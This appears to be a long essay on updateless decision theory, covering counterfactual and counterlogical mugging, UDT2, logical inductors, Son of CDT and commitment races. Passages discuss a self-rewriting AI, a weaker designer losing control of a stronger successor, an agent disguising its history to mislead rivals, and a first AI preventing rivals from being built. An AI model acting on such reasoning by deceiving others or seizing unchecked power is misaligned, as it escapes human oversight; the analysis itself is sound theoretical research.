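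Ngo first considered having the earlier self choose one plan for all the preferences it might turn out to have. It would then have to add up how well the plan satisfies what are in effect different agents, and there is no standard way to do so. Suppose a plan determines whether some metal and sugar go to an agent who wants only paperclips and would make one, or to an agent who wants only lollipops and would make ten. Giving them to the lollipop maker is better if a paperclip counts for less than ten lollipops, but the earlier state of knowledge doesn't determine how much a paperclip counts for. Ngo then suggested going back to earlier preferences as well as earlier knowledge, including preferences about how one's values should develop. He conceded that the earlier self might then tell the agent to change its utility function. By the end he had become suspicious of the idea of an earlier self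 that makes commitments.

One can reply that Dai's theory never required preferences to vary, since the utility function is part of the code and the agent keeps it. The tree-planting program can consider which policy would lead to the most trees, given a state of knowledge that leaves open whether it will ever run. Any given prior yields a definite answer, even if nobody at the time wanted those trees. The second version of Meacham's cohesive theory similarly combines initial credences with present utilities, whereas his first version needs initial utilities, which don't exist before the agent does. Ngo's objection therefore doesn't show that the proposal is incoherent for an agent with fixed values. It has more force for humans, who form their values gradually and partly from what they learn.

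Even with fixed values, the results can be hard to accept. In an example of Ngo's, one agent wants only paperclips, another wants only lollipops, and neither initially knows which will be easy to make. Suppose each has one unit of resources, which makes ten of the easy product or one of the hard one. Lollipops turn out to be easy. The lollipop agent says it had resolved to give its unit to the paperclip agent if paperclips were easy, provided the paperclip agent would do the same if lollipops were easy. If the paperclip agent starts from even odds, it averages 5.5 paperclips by refusing such deals and 10 by accepting them. An updateless paperclip agent therefore hands over its unit and makes no paperclips. Someone who disputed the example with Ngo pointed out that this conclusion depends on the prior, and that there is no privileged way to set it.

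### Commitments nobody made

The reason to follow a plan one never bound oneself to weakens as the vantage point moves back. At 5 pm Alice already existed, wanted what she wants now and would have made herself unyielding if she could. Her builders, if she had any, had a reason to make her unyielding, but that does not obviously give Alice a reason to be unyielding once she is running. Before anyone had thought of her, nobody had either reason. An agent that already runs Dai's algorithm needs no reason, because its code follows the plan. The difficulty is for an agent like Alice at 7 pm, who has to decide whether to start running that algorithm.

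A variant of counterfactual mugging is meant to show that self-interest is enough reason to pay. A perfect predictor tosses a coin, announces the result and asks the agent for $100. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor then gives the agent $10,000 if he predicts that it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900, and one that never pays gains nothing. This is a good argument against ignoring what one would have done in other circumstances. But it doesn't settle the original puzzle, because here an agent that expects to respond the same way to heads and tails can pay in order to get the $10,000 itself, whereas in counterfactual mugging the money would have gone to a version of the agent that doesn't exist.

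Elias Schmied, whose essay discussed the Bomb case, tries to avoid the difficulty by having a person actually commit, now, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. On his account, she then does the recommended act out of loyalty to her past self, and the theory needn't claim that the act is rational in the ordinary sense. She also doesn't need to list situations in advance, because she can work out whether the commitment covers a situation when she is in it.

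Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, objected that a causal agent who makes such a commitment only becomes Son of CDT and loses every race to commit first. Schmied answered that people hardly have this problem, because no one's predictions of them from before the commitment are accurate enough to matter. That seems right for people, but not for software that someone copied before it made the commitment. Another commenter thought the commitment would make a person updateless only about what she learned afterwards, because full updatelessness would look worse by her earlier decision theory. The commenter was glad that this avoids attempts to control whether one exists, but thought it doesn't go far enough in many ways. A tree-planting program that made such a commitment after starting up would keep the foundation's money.

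Schmied also reassures hesitant readers that if the commitment turns out to imply something crazy, they can decide that they never meant anything like that. This makes the commitment safer to adopt but less useful against a predictor, because a predictor who knows about this way out will expect Alice to take it at 8 pm, when the alternative is a crash, and will therefore dare.

To decide whose preferences count, a commenter proposed that agents choose their commitments behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which agent they will turn out to be. Schmied replied that this was roughly his preferred view. The proposal gives a clear answer in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because everyone does better if everyone commits to cooperating. Where one agent gains at another's expense, agents behind the veil again face Ngo's problem of comparing different agents' satisfactions.

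In Chicken it also removes the reason for always daring. Suppose the other driver's payoffs mirror Alice's, and someone behind the veil has an even chance of being either of them. If Alice yields, one driver gets 0 and the other −1, for an average of −0.5. If Alice always dares, the average is also −0.5 when the other driver is a predictor who swerves, but −10 when the other driver is crazy. Always daring has an expected value of −0.5 − 9.5p(C), which is worse than yielding whenever there is any chance of a crazy driver. Alice has a reason to always dare only from a vantage point where she doesn't know what the other driver has done but does know that she is Alice.

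## Going back to an earlier state of reasoning: logical updatelessness, from 2011

Alice can return to 5 pm by setting aside everything she has seen since. This doesn't help if, at 5 pm, she could already have worked out the other driver's move without seeing anything. Suppose he is a program, she has had a copy of it all along, and her computer is much faster than his. She runs the copy, which quickly forecasts what she will do and then dares. The result doesn't count as an observation, because it follows from what she already knew. But if she treats it as settled, she will swerve, as he forecast.

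To be ignorant of his move, Alice has to judge from a state in which she has less evidence and has drawn fewer conclusions. She would then be uncertain about what follows from what she already knows, which is called logical uncertainty. An agent that chooses its policy from such a state is logically updateless.

### A bet on a digit of pi

The sequel to Nesov's puzzle, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), replaces the coin with a digit of pi. The predictor says that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100 because it is even. He would have paid $10,000 if the digit had been odd, but only to an agent that would hand over the $100 if it were even. The later post *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls this counterlogical mugging.

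An agent that has not calculated the digit considers both cases equally likely, so paying is worth an expected $4,950 to it, as with the coin. Once it has calculated the digit, the case for paying looks much weaker than with the coin, because a coin that landed tails could have landed heads, whereas the 10,000th digit of pi could not have been odd.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying anyway. Suppose an AI has to write a program, P, to face the mugging on its behalf. The AI can't calculate the digit, but P will be able to. Deciding whether P pays amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI willing to bet on digits it hasn't calculated will therefore write P to pay, even though the digit will be as obvious to P as 2 + 2 = 4. If the AI would refuse in P's place, it disagrees with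 the program it would write.

P should still calculate in some cases. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) holds that an agent should pay in the mugging but calculate the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet. In the bet just described, the expected value before calculating is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 if the agent calculates first and accepts only when the digit is odd, compared with $4,950 if it accepts without calculating. In the mugging, a policy of refusing to pay when the digit is even is worth nothing, because the prize for an odd digit goes only to agents that would have paid. Judged from the same early state of reasoning, the agent should therefore use the calculation in the bet and disregard it in the mugging.

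In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), Dai asks how far to take this. An agent that wants only paperclips learns that the millionth digit of pi is odd, so it controls a universe that can yield 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could yield 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple agent now asks for control on the same grounds as Ngo's lollipop agent, because the paperclip and staple agents would have agreed to swap before they knew the digit. If the paperclip agent must honor that deal, must it also honor the deals it would have made without knowing whether the first digit of pi is odd?

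### What does the predictor calculate?

When the digit is odd, the predictor has to find out what the agent would have done had it been even. In Nesov's sequel, the predictor finds the procedure in the agent's code that tests whether the digit is odd, replaces its result with "even", and runs the rest of the code. A commenter objected that "what you would do if the digit were even" has no objective answer for an agent whose own arithmetic shows that the digit is odd. The result depends on how the predictor edits the code, so an agent that knew the predictor's method could rewrite itself to suit it.

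*Doubts about Updatelessness* develops this objection. A capable reasoner may calculate digits of pi in many ways at once, including encrypted calculations, random sampling and methods that check for errors, so there is no one place to make the change. A predictor that edits only the obvious places may reward one agent and not another because they differ in how well they hide their arithmetic, even though both reach the same conclusions in reality.

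The predictor could instead run the agent's unaltered code and tell it, falsely, that the digit is even. This test has a definite result, but an agent that can check the claim will find it false and conclude that it is in the test. It can then pay in the test, where paying costs nothing, and refuse whenever the digit really is even, so it collects $10,000 on odd digits and never loses $100. The puzzle is therefore hard only if the agent is too weak to check the digit, or if the predictor's edit also changes how the agent checks it.

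This objection doesn't apply to the case of the AI that writes P if the predictor reads P's code and finds a plain instruction to pay when the digit is even. He then only has to know a fact about the program, not imagine different mathematics.

### Dai's UDT2

Dai had described a version of Alice's problem earlier, in a January 2011 message about a game between two updateless agents, reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. He called it "unintentional simulation". A and B play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. A must answer within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation, and B has vastly more. While B works out the consequences of each of its possible answers, it is likely to simulate A and learn A's answer. B then betrays A, because A's answer now seems fixed. B has still followed the rule against updating on observations, since it has observed nothing.

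Dai thought A should turn itself into a program, K, that simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both of them turned into K within some time limit. If B proves that A becomes K, B can easily prove that A will betray it unless B also becomes K in time. Simulating A then gives B a reason to cooperate.

To let an agent reason this way, Dai made two changes to his theory. The agent now chooses among the programs it could turn into, and it also chooses how long to think beforehand. One of his variants of Newcomb's problem shows why thinking time matters. A predictor simulates the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and counts it as a one-boxer only if the simulation takes one box within that time. The agent can think for 10²⁰⁰ steps, but it loses the prize if it uses them all.

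The procedure he sketched, UDT2, runs as follows:

1. A module estimates the probabilities of logical statements and refines them as it runs. The agent interrupts it at intervals.
2. At each interruption, the agent asks the module what would follow if it turned into T now, for every program T.
3. It runs the T with the highest expected utility on its input. One candidate is the program that lets the module continue for another period and then asks again.

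Dai said he didn't yet know how to state this precisely, and when he reposted the message he wrote that he was not very happy with the idea.

Later writers use the name UDT2 for a simpler procedure. An agent goes back to some earlier state of knowledge, does a small, limited search there for the policy with the highest expected utility, and then applies that policy to everything it knows now. In the mugging, the agent goes back to before it calculated the digit and finds the policy of paying on even digits. It now knows that the digit is 8, so it pays. Alice goes back to before she ran the other driver's program, finds that always daring is best if he is probably a predictor, and dares.

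For an agent that has run UDT2 since it was switched on, the versions give much the same results, because the agent did pass through an early state and choose its program there. The backward version also applies to agents that never chose a program that way, such as Alice if she first hears of UDT2 at 7 pm.

### Delegating to a stronger successor

In simple models of updateless choice, the agent knows every logical truth from the start and learns only from observation. Its earliest self is as capable as any later one, so it can list what its later selves should do after each observation. An agent that also learns mathematics cannot do this. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* points out that such an agent's early self has to hand over to a later self that reasons better, by choosing a complicated program that the early self doesn't understand. A person directing an AI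 more capable than themselves is in the same position. The weaker party starts out in control because it designs the stronger one, but it may not keep that control.

The program the early self chooses is its policy. A policy for hard calculations specifies how to act on each possible result, and a program can implement one by doing the calculations and acting on the results. So any agent that gains computing power and can rewrite itself is already choosing, with limited reasoning, what its stronger version will do. The result is the logically updateless version of the agent, which LessWrong writers call its "Son of".

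This leaves open which decision rule the early reasoner uses to compare programs. Writers on updatelessness often assume that it is evidential, but a causal reasoner writes a Son of CDT, which remains vulnerable to forecasts made before it was written. Suppose a causal reasoner cannot calculate the digit of pi and has to write the successor that will face the mugging. If the predictor relies on a copy of the reasoner that he made beforehand, its chance of the $10,000 is the same whatever it writes. A successor that pays costs it 0.5 × $100 = $50 on average, so it writes one that refuses. An evidential reasoner writes a successor that pays, because writing it is evidence that the predictor foresaw this. Not knowing the digit therefore does not close Alice's gap if she still ranks policies by their causal effects.

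Some people dislike defining an agent as whatever another agent would write. To know what such an agent does, we have to predict the program and then its behavior, and the reasons for liking the original rule may not apply to the program it writes. Others reply that if we trust a rule's decisions, we should trust its choice of successor, and that if we don't, we have a problem anyway. A more formal approach asks when an agent would choose to keep its own properties. Earlier research mostly studied agents that have to prove that their actions meet some criterion, and ran into Löb's theorem, which limits what a proof system can establish about its own reliability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results for agents that maximize expected utility instead, including several versions of updateless decision theory.

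### How long should the early reasoner think?

Dai's objection to proposals of this kind, including his own, was that someone has to decide how much computation the early reasoner gets. With too little, its logical probabilities are noisy and it may choose a terrible policy. With too much, it works out facts it would have done better to ignore and does worse in bargains like the one over paperclips and staples.

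Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) formalizes this choice with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, much as a betting market sets prices, and improves them in stages. An agent that can run the inductor for n stages chooses its policy using the beliefs from a much earlier stage, f(n). The policy then determines how the agent uses its beliefs from stage n. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, an agent with a million stages chooses its policy at about stage 20.

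This agent pays in counterlogical mugging if the digit is too hard to calculate by stage f(n). If f grows more slowly, the agent also pays on easier digits, but it takes longer to arrive at sensible policies. The tree-planting program hands over a tenth of its money only if it has not yet worked out by stage f(n) that it exists. Demski offers no principled way to choose f. Different amounts of computing power give different pictures of what depends on the agent's choice, and he thinks no single picture is the correct one.

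A reasoner that could recognize its own weakness might choose a policy of waiting. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski notes that logical induction guarantees almost nothing about early beliefs, including whether they reflect how poor they are. He also describes thinking longer as a kind of updating, so an agent that waits gives up some of the updatelessness it sought by going back to an earlier state of reasoning.

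Competition makes this worse. Dai pointed out that if several groups are building AIs, each has an incentive to give its AI's early reasoner less time than would otherwise be best, so that its AI commits before working out the others' commitments and the other AIs have to adjust to it. In Demski's words, two such agents are in "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

The researcher whose proposal Dai was criticizing answered that he would leave the amount of computation adjustable and try to prove that the agent does well if the amount is high enough and the problems are distant enough. He conceded that this would not solve the problem, though it might show what a solution would achieve. Ngo asked Demski whether an even earlier stage could choose how to use stage f(n). Martín Soto replied that extra layers protect better against unwelcome facts but also lead to more silly decisions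 by the earliest layer. Soto considers the general problem unsolvable because a reasoner would have to know in advance which facts to take into account. It could know this only by thinking about them, which it was trying to avoid, or by luckily starting with the right prior.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* suggests that an agent should take into account every fact that stays the same in the predictor's hypothetical case. Suppose a predictor asks the agent for $1 if a random bit is 0, and pays the agent $2 if the bit is 1, provided the agent would have paid on a 0. A clue, equally likely to be 1 or 0, matches the bit 75% of the time. An agent that always pays expects 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. An agent that looks at the clue and pays only if it is 1 expects 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1), or about $0.63. Looking helps because the predictor leaves the clue as it was when he imagines the bit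 being 0. If he always imagined the clue as 0 too, an agent that refuses on a clue of 0 would never get the $2.

This rule is more useful than a fixed amount of computation because it sorts facts by their role in the problem rather than by how hard they are to work out. But it requires the agent to know what the predictor would vary, and Soto's point applies to that knowledge too. An agent that learns it by fully simulating the predictor will also learn his move.

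Going back too far also has practical drawbacks. A policy chosen in extreme ignorance is hard to compute and unlikely to suit the situation, and other agents will struggle to anticipate it, which defeats the purpose of committing to it. One defender of UDT2 therefore favored choosing from a state only modestly less informed than the present one, for the medium term but not permanently. He hoped the need to be predictable would counter the pressure to decide ever earlier, but claimed only that something like UDT2 might find the balance.

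### Whose earlier state?

Logical time orders facts by how much reasoning it takes to reach them. For a logical inductor, "the same agent, earlier in logical time" has a clear meaning, because an earlier stage, such as stage 20, is a definite state that the agent can recompute exactly. If Alice deliberated in a human way for years before becoming a program at 7 pm, she has no such stages.

An agent could go back to what it believed on some earlier date. But it may have learned its mathematics before its evidence. Like Meacham's robot that wakes up knowing the coin landed tails, an agent built with the digit of pi already in its memory has no earlier state without that knowledge to go back to, so it refuses to pay.

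She could instead keep her present mind and delete some of its conclusions. That may work for the 10,000th digit of pi, on which little else depends. Deleting the fact that there are infinitely many primes is much harder, since a mind that didn't know this would probably have to lack much of its ability to do mathematics. Ngo has made this comparison, and he is less tempted to pay in a mugging based on the primes.

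Alice could instead run a new, weak reasoner on the evidence she had at 5 pm. Its conclusions would depend on the order in which it considers questions. After a thousand steps, a reasoner that starts with digits of pi may know that the digit is 8 and refuse to pay, while one that starts with the other driver's program does not know the digit and pays. Both will reach the same conclusions if they run for long enough, so Alice cannot tell from what she knows at 7 pm which of them was her earlier self.

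One response is to drop the requirement that the agent was ever actually in the earlier state. Forgetting something turns an agent into a different, more ignorant agent, so deciding how much to forget means deciding whose policy to follow. Agents who need to coordinate could build a shared reasoner from whatever they all know about one another and let it guide each of them, even if none of them was ever in its state. This works better for A and B in the Prisoner's Dilemma than for Alice, because A and B both gain from cooperating, while the other driver doesn't want a shared reasoner that tells Alice to dare. He made his forecast by studying Alice as she was, so if at 7 pm she adopts the policy of a reasoner she never was, it will have deterred him only if he foresaw that she would choose that reasoner.

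## Would a causal agent choose to reach back? The debate from 2018

Alice has to decide at 7 pm whether to become an agent that acts on an earlier state of knowledge, and she makes that decision as a causal agent. Reaching back would mean making herself unyielding even towards a driver who forecast her policy at 6 pm, and she reasoned that she shouldn't. Since 2018 people have argued about how much an agent like her would lose by refusing, and whether causal reasoning requires her to refuse.

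### What reaching back costs at 7 pm

Let d be Alice's credence at 7 pm that the driver has already dared. As she worked out then, reaching back costs her 9d and gains her nothing, because nothing she does at 7 can change d. (This figure and the later calculations about Alice are illustrations with the payoffs from Chicken, not published results.)

In Retro Blackmail, the amount an agent would spend to keep the ability to give in depends on how sure it is that the blackmailer expects it to pay. Soares and Fallenstein's figure of $49 million assumes an agent that is certain of this. An agent with doubts would spend less.

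Alice can't pick d freely, because she knows how she reasons. Suppose the driver's forecasts are 99% accurate. If she is set on staying able to yield, d is 0.99 and reaching back would leave her 8.91 worse off. If she were set on reaching back, d would be 0.01 and it would leave her 0.09 worse off. She has a causal reason not to reach back in either case, but in the second, any side benefit above 0.09 would outweigh it. If his forecasts were perfect and she were certain that she would reach back, she would also be certain that he had swerved, and she would have no causal reason to prefer either successor.

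An agent that treats correlations as reasons, such as an evidential agent, uses a different d for each policy. It reaches back if a dare is less than a tenth as likely under an unyielding policy as under a yielding one, which is the case against the 99% accurate driver.

However, the driver must have foreseen the decision she makes at 7. One forum commenter imagined a predictor who can work out what each decision theory recommends but not which theory a wavering person will adopt. If the driver is like that, d is the same whichever policy Alice adopts, and an evidential Alice, too, loses 9d by reaching back.

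### Yudkowsky and Cohen on the ultimatum game

In a 2018 Facebook discussion, the AI researcher Michael Cohen asked why anyone expected a superintelligent causal agent with the right goals to fail. He thought it more than 99% likely that such an agent would secure a good future for humanity. He understood that it would soon rewrite itself and trusted whatever it chose to become.

Yudkowsky answered with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and, if the other refuses it, neither gets anything. He calls the family of theories that, like Dai's, count logical dependence as well as causal influence "logical decision theory". An agent following such a theory can predictably refuse any offer below $9.99. A causal proposer who knows this offers $9.99 and keeps a cent, since a cent is better than nothing.

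Cohen asked whether a causal agent that could freely rewrite itself, before any other such AI existed, could make itself unexploitable by the time a dangerous rival appeared. Yudkowsky said no, summarizing his view as "CDT agents lose all the precommitment wars". He argued that the causal agent predicts the rival will ignore its rewriting, because the rival has simulated its reasoning and worked out how to exploit it. A successor that insisted on an even split would get nothing from such a rival, while one that offers $9.99 keeps a cent, so the causal agent builds the successor that offers $9.99. That successor reasons the same way about whatever it builds, so its descendants are exploited too.

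This is Alice's reasoning at 7 pm with a cent at stake. It assumes that the rival's refusal does not depend on the successor, which is less obvious in Cohen's scenario, where the rival does not exist yet, than it is for Alice. A rival that examines the successor and demands whatever it will concede is responding to the rewriting, so a causal agent has good reason to build a successor that holds out against it. Yudkowsky's claim holds only for a rival that disregards the successor and works out from the original agent's reasoning what that agent would build. The rival would not need a copy of the original code to do this, only the knowledge that the original agent reasoned causally. But a rival that looked at the successor and then chose to disregard it because such successors give in would be responding to the rewriting.

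Cohen also doubted that anyone could say which agents count as a causal agent's "sons". They can't be all the agents created after some causal agent existed, since some humans have probably been causal reasoners already. He asked whether an AI built on logical decision theory would be offered one cent because its programmer had a causal ancestor. Yudkowsky replied that Son of CDT is a particular algorithm that causal agents tend to arrive at. This answers the point about ancestry, because a rival only needs to know that the program it faces will give in, not who wrote it.

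Cohen was not persuaded. He thought the successor could be almost anything, depending on which adversaries it was likely to meet. If future rivals would treat some kind of agent fairly, the causal agent would build that kind. Another commenter went further, suggesting that an agent that expected the world to reward choosing in alphabetical order might turn itself into one that does. Both are right about what a causal agent tries to do, but Cohen's conclusion follows only if rivals respond to what the successor is. If they respond to what they have worked out about its maker, building a different successor does not change their behavior.

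Cohen had a further objection, though he admitted that it conceded a lot. The first AI of this kind, if it were powerful enough, would prevent anyone from building a rival able to challenge it. If it couldn't do that, he would not call the outcome a success. On this view, the causal agent's weakness is real but doesn't matter as long as the agent meets no serious rival.

Even without rivals, a causal agent might miss gains from agents it can't affect causally. In a separate discussion, a commenter called this a potentially catastrophic loss, because they thought most of the value anyone could create lies in causally disconnected parts of a multiverse. Their opponent replied that nobody can do anything for those places.

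Linda Linsefors pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument assumes the rival knows the successor's history. The successor could hide that history, pose as an agent that had always followed logical decision theory, or leave the rival unsure. Suppose a driver with the same payoffs as Alice meets her and can't tell whether she will yield. He gets −1 if he swerves. If he dares, he gets 0 when she yields and −10 when she doesn't, so he should dare only if he is more than 90% sure that she will yield. Hiding her history therefore protects Alice if at least one in ten of the agents who look like her are unyielding.

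A causal agent would adopt such a disguise, because hiding its history changes what later rivals believe. The disguise doesn't help Alice against the driver who scanned her at 6, because he made his move before she had anything to hide.

### Would the successor be fully updateless?

According to Arbital, Son of CDT still takes both boxes when the predictor relied on the code of the agent that built Son of CDT. Some forum commenters have argued that a causal agent would do better to build a successor that takes only one box in that case too.

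One commenter imagined a causal agent that wants paperclips and can hand control to either of two successors. The first follows logical decision theory everywhere, and the second follows it only for forecasts made after the handover. The first wins the million in every version of Newcomb's problem and can buy more paperclips with it, so the commenter expected a causal agent to choose that successor.

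This argument compares how two kinds of agent usually fare, but it should compare the effects of choosing each one. If the predictor made his forecast before the handover, the million is equally likely to be there whichever successor takes over, and the one with the exception collects an extra $1,000. The commenter later conceded that they had assumed starting a successor would force the predictor to make a new forecast. If it did, the forecast would come after the handover, and both successors would take one box.

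In a similar argument, a predictor examines the agent at 6:59 and knows that it will rewrite itself at 7 to take one box from then on. On this view, the agent has no reason to write an exception for him. But a causal agent at 7 does not treat the predictor's foresight as a reason to take one box. An agent that did would take one box without rewriting itself.

The commenter who made this argument noticed an ambiguity in how much the agent can specify when it rewrites itself. If it can write a rule for every situation, it will write the exception. If it can choose only between whole theories, it has to compare their average results. Suppose Alice can become either an agent that always yields to dares or one that never does, and that every driver whose forecast predates the rewriting has already dared. By never yielding, she gains 1 against each driver who responds to the rewriting and loses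 9 against each of the others. A causal Alice then chooses never to yield if more than 90% of the drivers she will meet respond to the rewriting.

Another commenter was drawn to a commitment without exceptions because it is simpler. He imagined two friends who accept causal decision theory and, after talking it over, resolve to take one box from now on. A predictor who reads a transcript of their conversation will respond to their resolution, but one who has read only the meeting's agenda will not, because the agenda is the same whatever they resolve. The commenter could see no benefit in extending the resolution to the second predictor.

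The commenter also doubted that anyone could predict much from an agenda, and that doubt is part of why the example is persuasive. If the agenda did reveal how the meeting would end, an evidential agent would extend the resolution, but a causal agent still wouldn't, because its reason doesn't depend on the forecast's accuracy.

Another commenter explained this by describing CDT in terms of what an agent cares about. A causal agent acts as though it doesn't care about anything it can no longer affect, which covers more of the world as time passes. Rewriting itself stops the agent from losing concern for anything else, but it can't restore the concern already lost, because that would mean giving up something it still cares about for something it doesn't. The people who expect the exception have the better argument here, at least for an agent that can write itself any rule without penalty.

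### Witnesses and unverifiable dates

Real agents face consequences that this ideal agent does not, and some of them give a causal agent ordinary reasons to act as if it had reached back. Suppose that later drivers will hear what Alice does at 8 pm but won't learn that the driver's forecast came before she rewrote herself. If they hear that she swerved, they will expect her to yield, so they will dare. If she yields to them too, she loses 1 each time. If she dares back at 8 pm, she loses 9 more than if she swerves, so daring back is worthwhile if it deters more than nine later drivers.

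But this gives her a reason only when others are watching, and a careful successor would still swerve when nobody was. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, likewise thinks agents gain from being the kind that observers treat better, but he distinguishes this from doing what would have helped if others had been able to observe it.

The exception is also hard to apply. Alice's successor yields to drivers whose forecasts predate the rewriting, so every driver has an incentive to claim that his forecast is that old, and she may have no way to check. If she believes such claims, everyone will make them and dare, and she will get −1 each time. If she ignores them, her result depends on the share g of drivers who would make the claim and really did commit themselves on the basis of an old forecast. Those drivers dare and she crashes, while the rest see her policy and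 swerve, so she averages −10g. Ignoring the claims is better if fewer than one in ten are genuine.

This is the same threshold Alice faced with crazy drivers when she judged from 5 pm. A causal agent sees a driver who relied on an old scan as like a crazy driver, since nothing she does now will influence him. If few drivers hold old scans and she can't identify them, causal reasoning alone leads her to be unyielding towards everyone. That conclusion is less likely to hold for software whose code many people copied early on.

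### What if Alice is the simulation?

A predictor might make his forecast by simulating the agent in so much detail that an agent facing the choice can't tell whether it is real or simulated. Scott Aaronson and Radford Neal raised this possibility in the mid-2000s, and Cooper and colleagues work out what a causal agent should do in that situation.

In Newcomb's problem, a simulated agent's choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. If the agent thinks it has a 1/2 chance of being simulated, taking one box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking two. A causal agent therefore takes one box, without counting any influence over the past. This works only if a simulated agent cares about how much money the real one gets, not just about what happens to itself.

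Suppose the driver made his forecast by simulating Alice at 7 pm, and let s be her credence that she is the simulation. If she is the simulation, making herself unyielding causes him to swerve, so a real Alice who would have yielded gains 1, getting 0 instead of −1. If she is real, she loses 9d by reaching back, as before. So reaching back has the higher expected payoff if s is greater than 9d(1 − s).

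With one simulated Alice and one real Alice, s is naturally 1/2, and reaching back is worthwhile only if d is below 1/9. But an Alice who expects to yield, and who knows that the simulation is perfect, is sure that the driver dared, so d is 1 and s would have to be above 9/10. Running more simulations doesn't strengthen the case for reaching back. If the driver runs ten and acts on one of them at random, Alice is more likely to be a simulation, but each simulated choice determines what he does only a tenth as often.

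However, the gain of 1 assumes that the real Alice would yield. If she is unyielding, the simulated Alice saves her from a crash by making the driver swerve, which is a gain of 10. Let p be the probability that Alice makes herself unyielding, which is the same for both copies. If she is the simulation, her average gain is 1 + 9p. If she is real, she loses 9(1 − p) on average, because the driver dares with probability 1 − p. With s at 1/2, the gain and loss compare as follows.

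| Alice's probability of making herself unyielding | Gain from doing so if she is the simulation | Cost of doing so if she is real | What causal reasoning favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | Yielding |
| 1/4 | 3.25 | 6.75 | Yielding |
| 4/9 | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| 3/4 | 7.75 | 2.25 | Being unyielding |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | Being unyielding |

The chance that Alice is a simulation gives her a causal reason to reach back if she is more than 4/9 likely to do so, and a reason not to if she is less likely than that. An agent that has always reasoned as she did at 7 pm starts out very unlikely to reach back and stays that way. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because a simulated one-boxer adds $1,000,000 to the real agent's payoff whatever the real agent does.

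This fits what Cooper and colleagues prove. If the agent assigns its credences about which copy it is in a suitable way, causal reasoning always permits the policy that was best from the outset. But it can also permit bad policies. Suppose the driver simulates Alice 60% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, so he predicts her correctly 80% of the time. Alice's expected payoff against him is −2 if she is unyielding and −0.8 if she yields. But if she is already unyielding, she has a causal reason to stay that way, because she might be the simulation whose choice prevents a crash.

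*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* argues that the possibility of being in the predictor's simulation would make both causal and evidential agents updateless, and so make them rich. This seems right in counterfactual mugging. An agent that hears "tails" may be in the simulation the predictor runs to decide whether to pay out on heads. If the agent gives this a 50% chance and cares about the real agent's money, paying has the same expected value as the policy of paying had before the toss. But the claim is too strong in Chicken, where yielding can remain a stable choice.

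The simulation argument also needs the predictor's method to leave the agent unsure whether it is real or simulated. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction even when nobody literally simulates it, because anything the agent expects to act exactly as it does might count as a copy of it. This is plausible if the driver's forecast runs through Alice's reasoning in detail. It is harder to believe if he merely reasoned that she follows CDT and that causal agents yield to drivers who have already moved. That short argument is enough to predict her at 7 pm, and it involves no simulated Alice who could wonder whether she is real.

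### Reaching back without a causal reason

Alice might also come to reach back because she changes her mind about decision theory, without having calculated that reaching back would benefit her. Dai has argued that any theory people write down is likely to have flaws that other agents can exploit. He would therefore prefer a highly capable AI to use its computing power on philosophy until it can work out from that what to do next. He sees a serious risk that the AI would get the philosophy wrong. He worries less about it settling on CDT or Son of CDT than about it making a subtler mistake, such as simulating a rival for too long and so giving the rival a reason to commit first.

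Yudkowsky had written in 2012 that he distrusted any plan to have an AI compute the answer to a philosophical problem that its makers could not solve. Such problems are hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, and more computing power does not provide one.

Reflection could change Alice's policy only if her causal reasoning does not control the reflection. A strictly causal agent at 7 pm would treat thinking about decision theory as one more act with consequences. If it expected reflection to make it unyielding, it would count that as a loss of 9d and stop reflecting, just as Soares and Fallenstein's machine would pay to avoid a patch. For a human, though, accepting CDT is an opinion, which arguments can change.

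Even so, changing it can be difficult. One defender of CDT admitted that he would betray an exact twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma, though he would rather be someone who didn't. He thought only a lobotomy could make him that person, because he would always ask why he should cooperate when his choice can't alter mathematical facts. He had once got himself to jump off a rock into a lake by stepping up and jumping before he could hesitate, and he thought he might cooperate the same way, but he couldn't endorse doing so on reflection. His opponent agreed that nobody can change mathematics and said they would still cooperate.

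Well-informed people still disagree about this, which DiGiovanni takes as evidence that superintelligent agents might not all arrive at the same theory. If so, we can't safely assume that a causal agent would eventually conclude that it should reach back.

An AI might also learn in training that it does better when it keeps commitments that others can see, even when keeping them hurts, and generalize this into a habit of acting on commitments it never made. DiGiovanni grants that logical decision theory may be the simplest generalization of such training. But he expects training to select against the theory wherever following it loses resources, as when an agent pays in a counterfactual mugging that it had no chance to prepare for. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, he also stresses that a theory can maximize expected utility by its own standards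 without its followers acquiring more resources.

The strength of this selection depends on how often always daring leads to a worse outcome. Suppose that on one evening in a thousand during training, Alice meets a driver who has already dared because of an old forecast. Always daring then lowers her average payoff by 0.009 per evening compared with a habit that includes the exception, and the simpler habit might well survive so small a penalty. But nothing in this training rewards reaching back as such, so reaching back would be a by-product of training for something else.

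It also matters whether the prediction comes before or after the training. If Alice becomes unyielding in training and a driver scans her afterwards, her training causes him to swerve, so she doesn't need to reach back. Reaching back makes a difference only against someone who made a prediction before the training, such as a person who saw the plans for it and correctly predicted how she would turn out.

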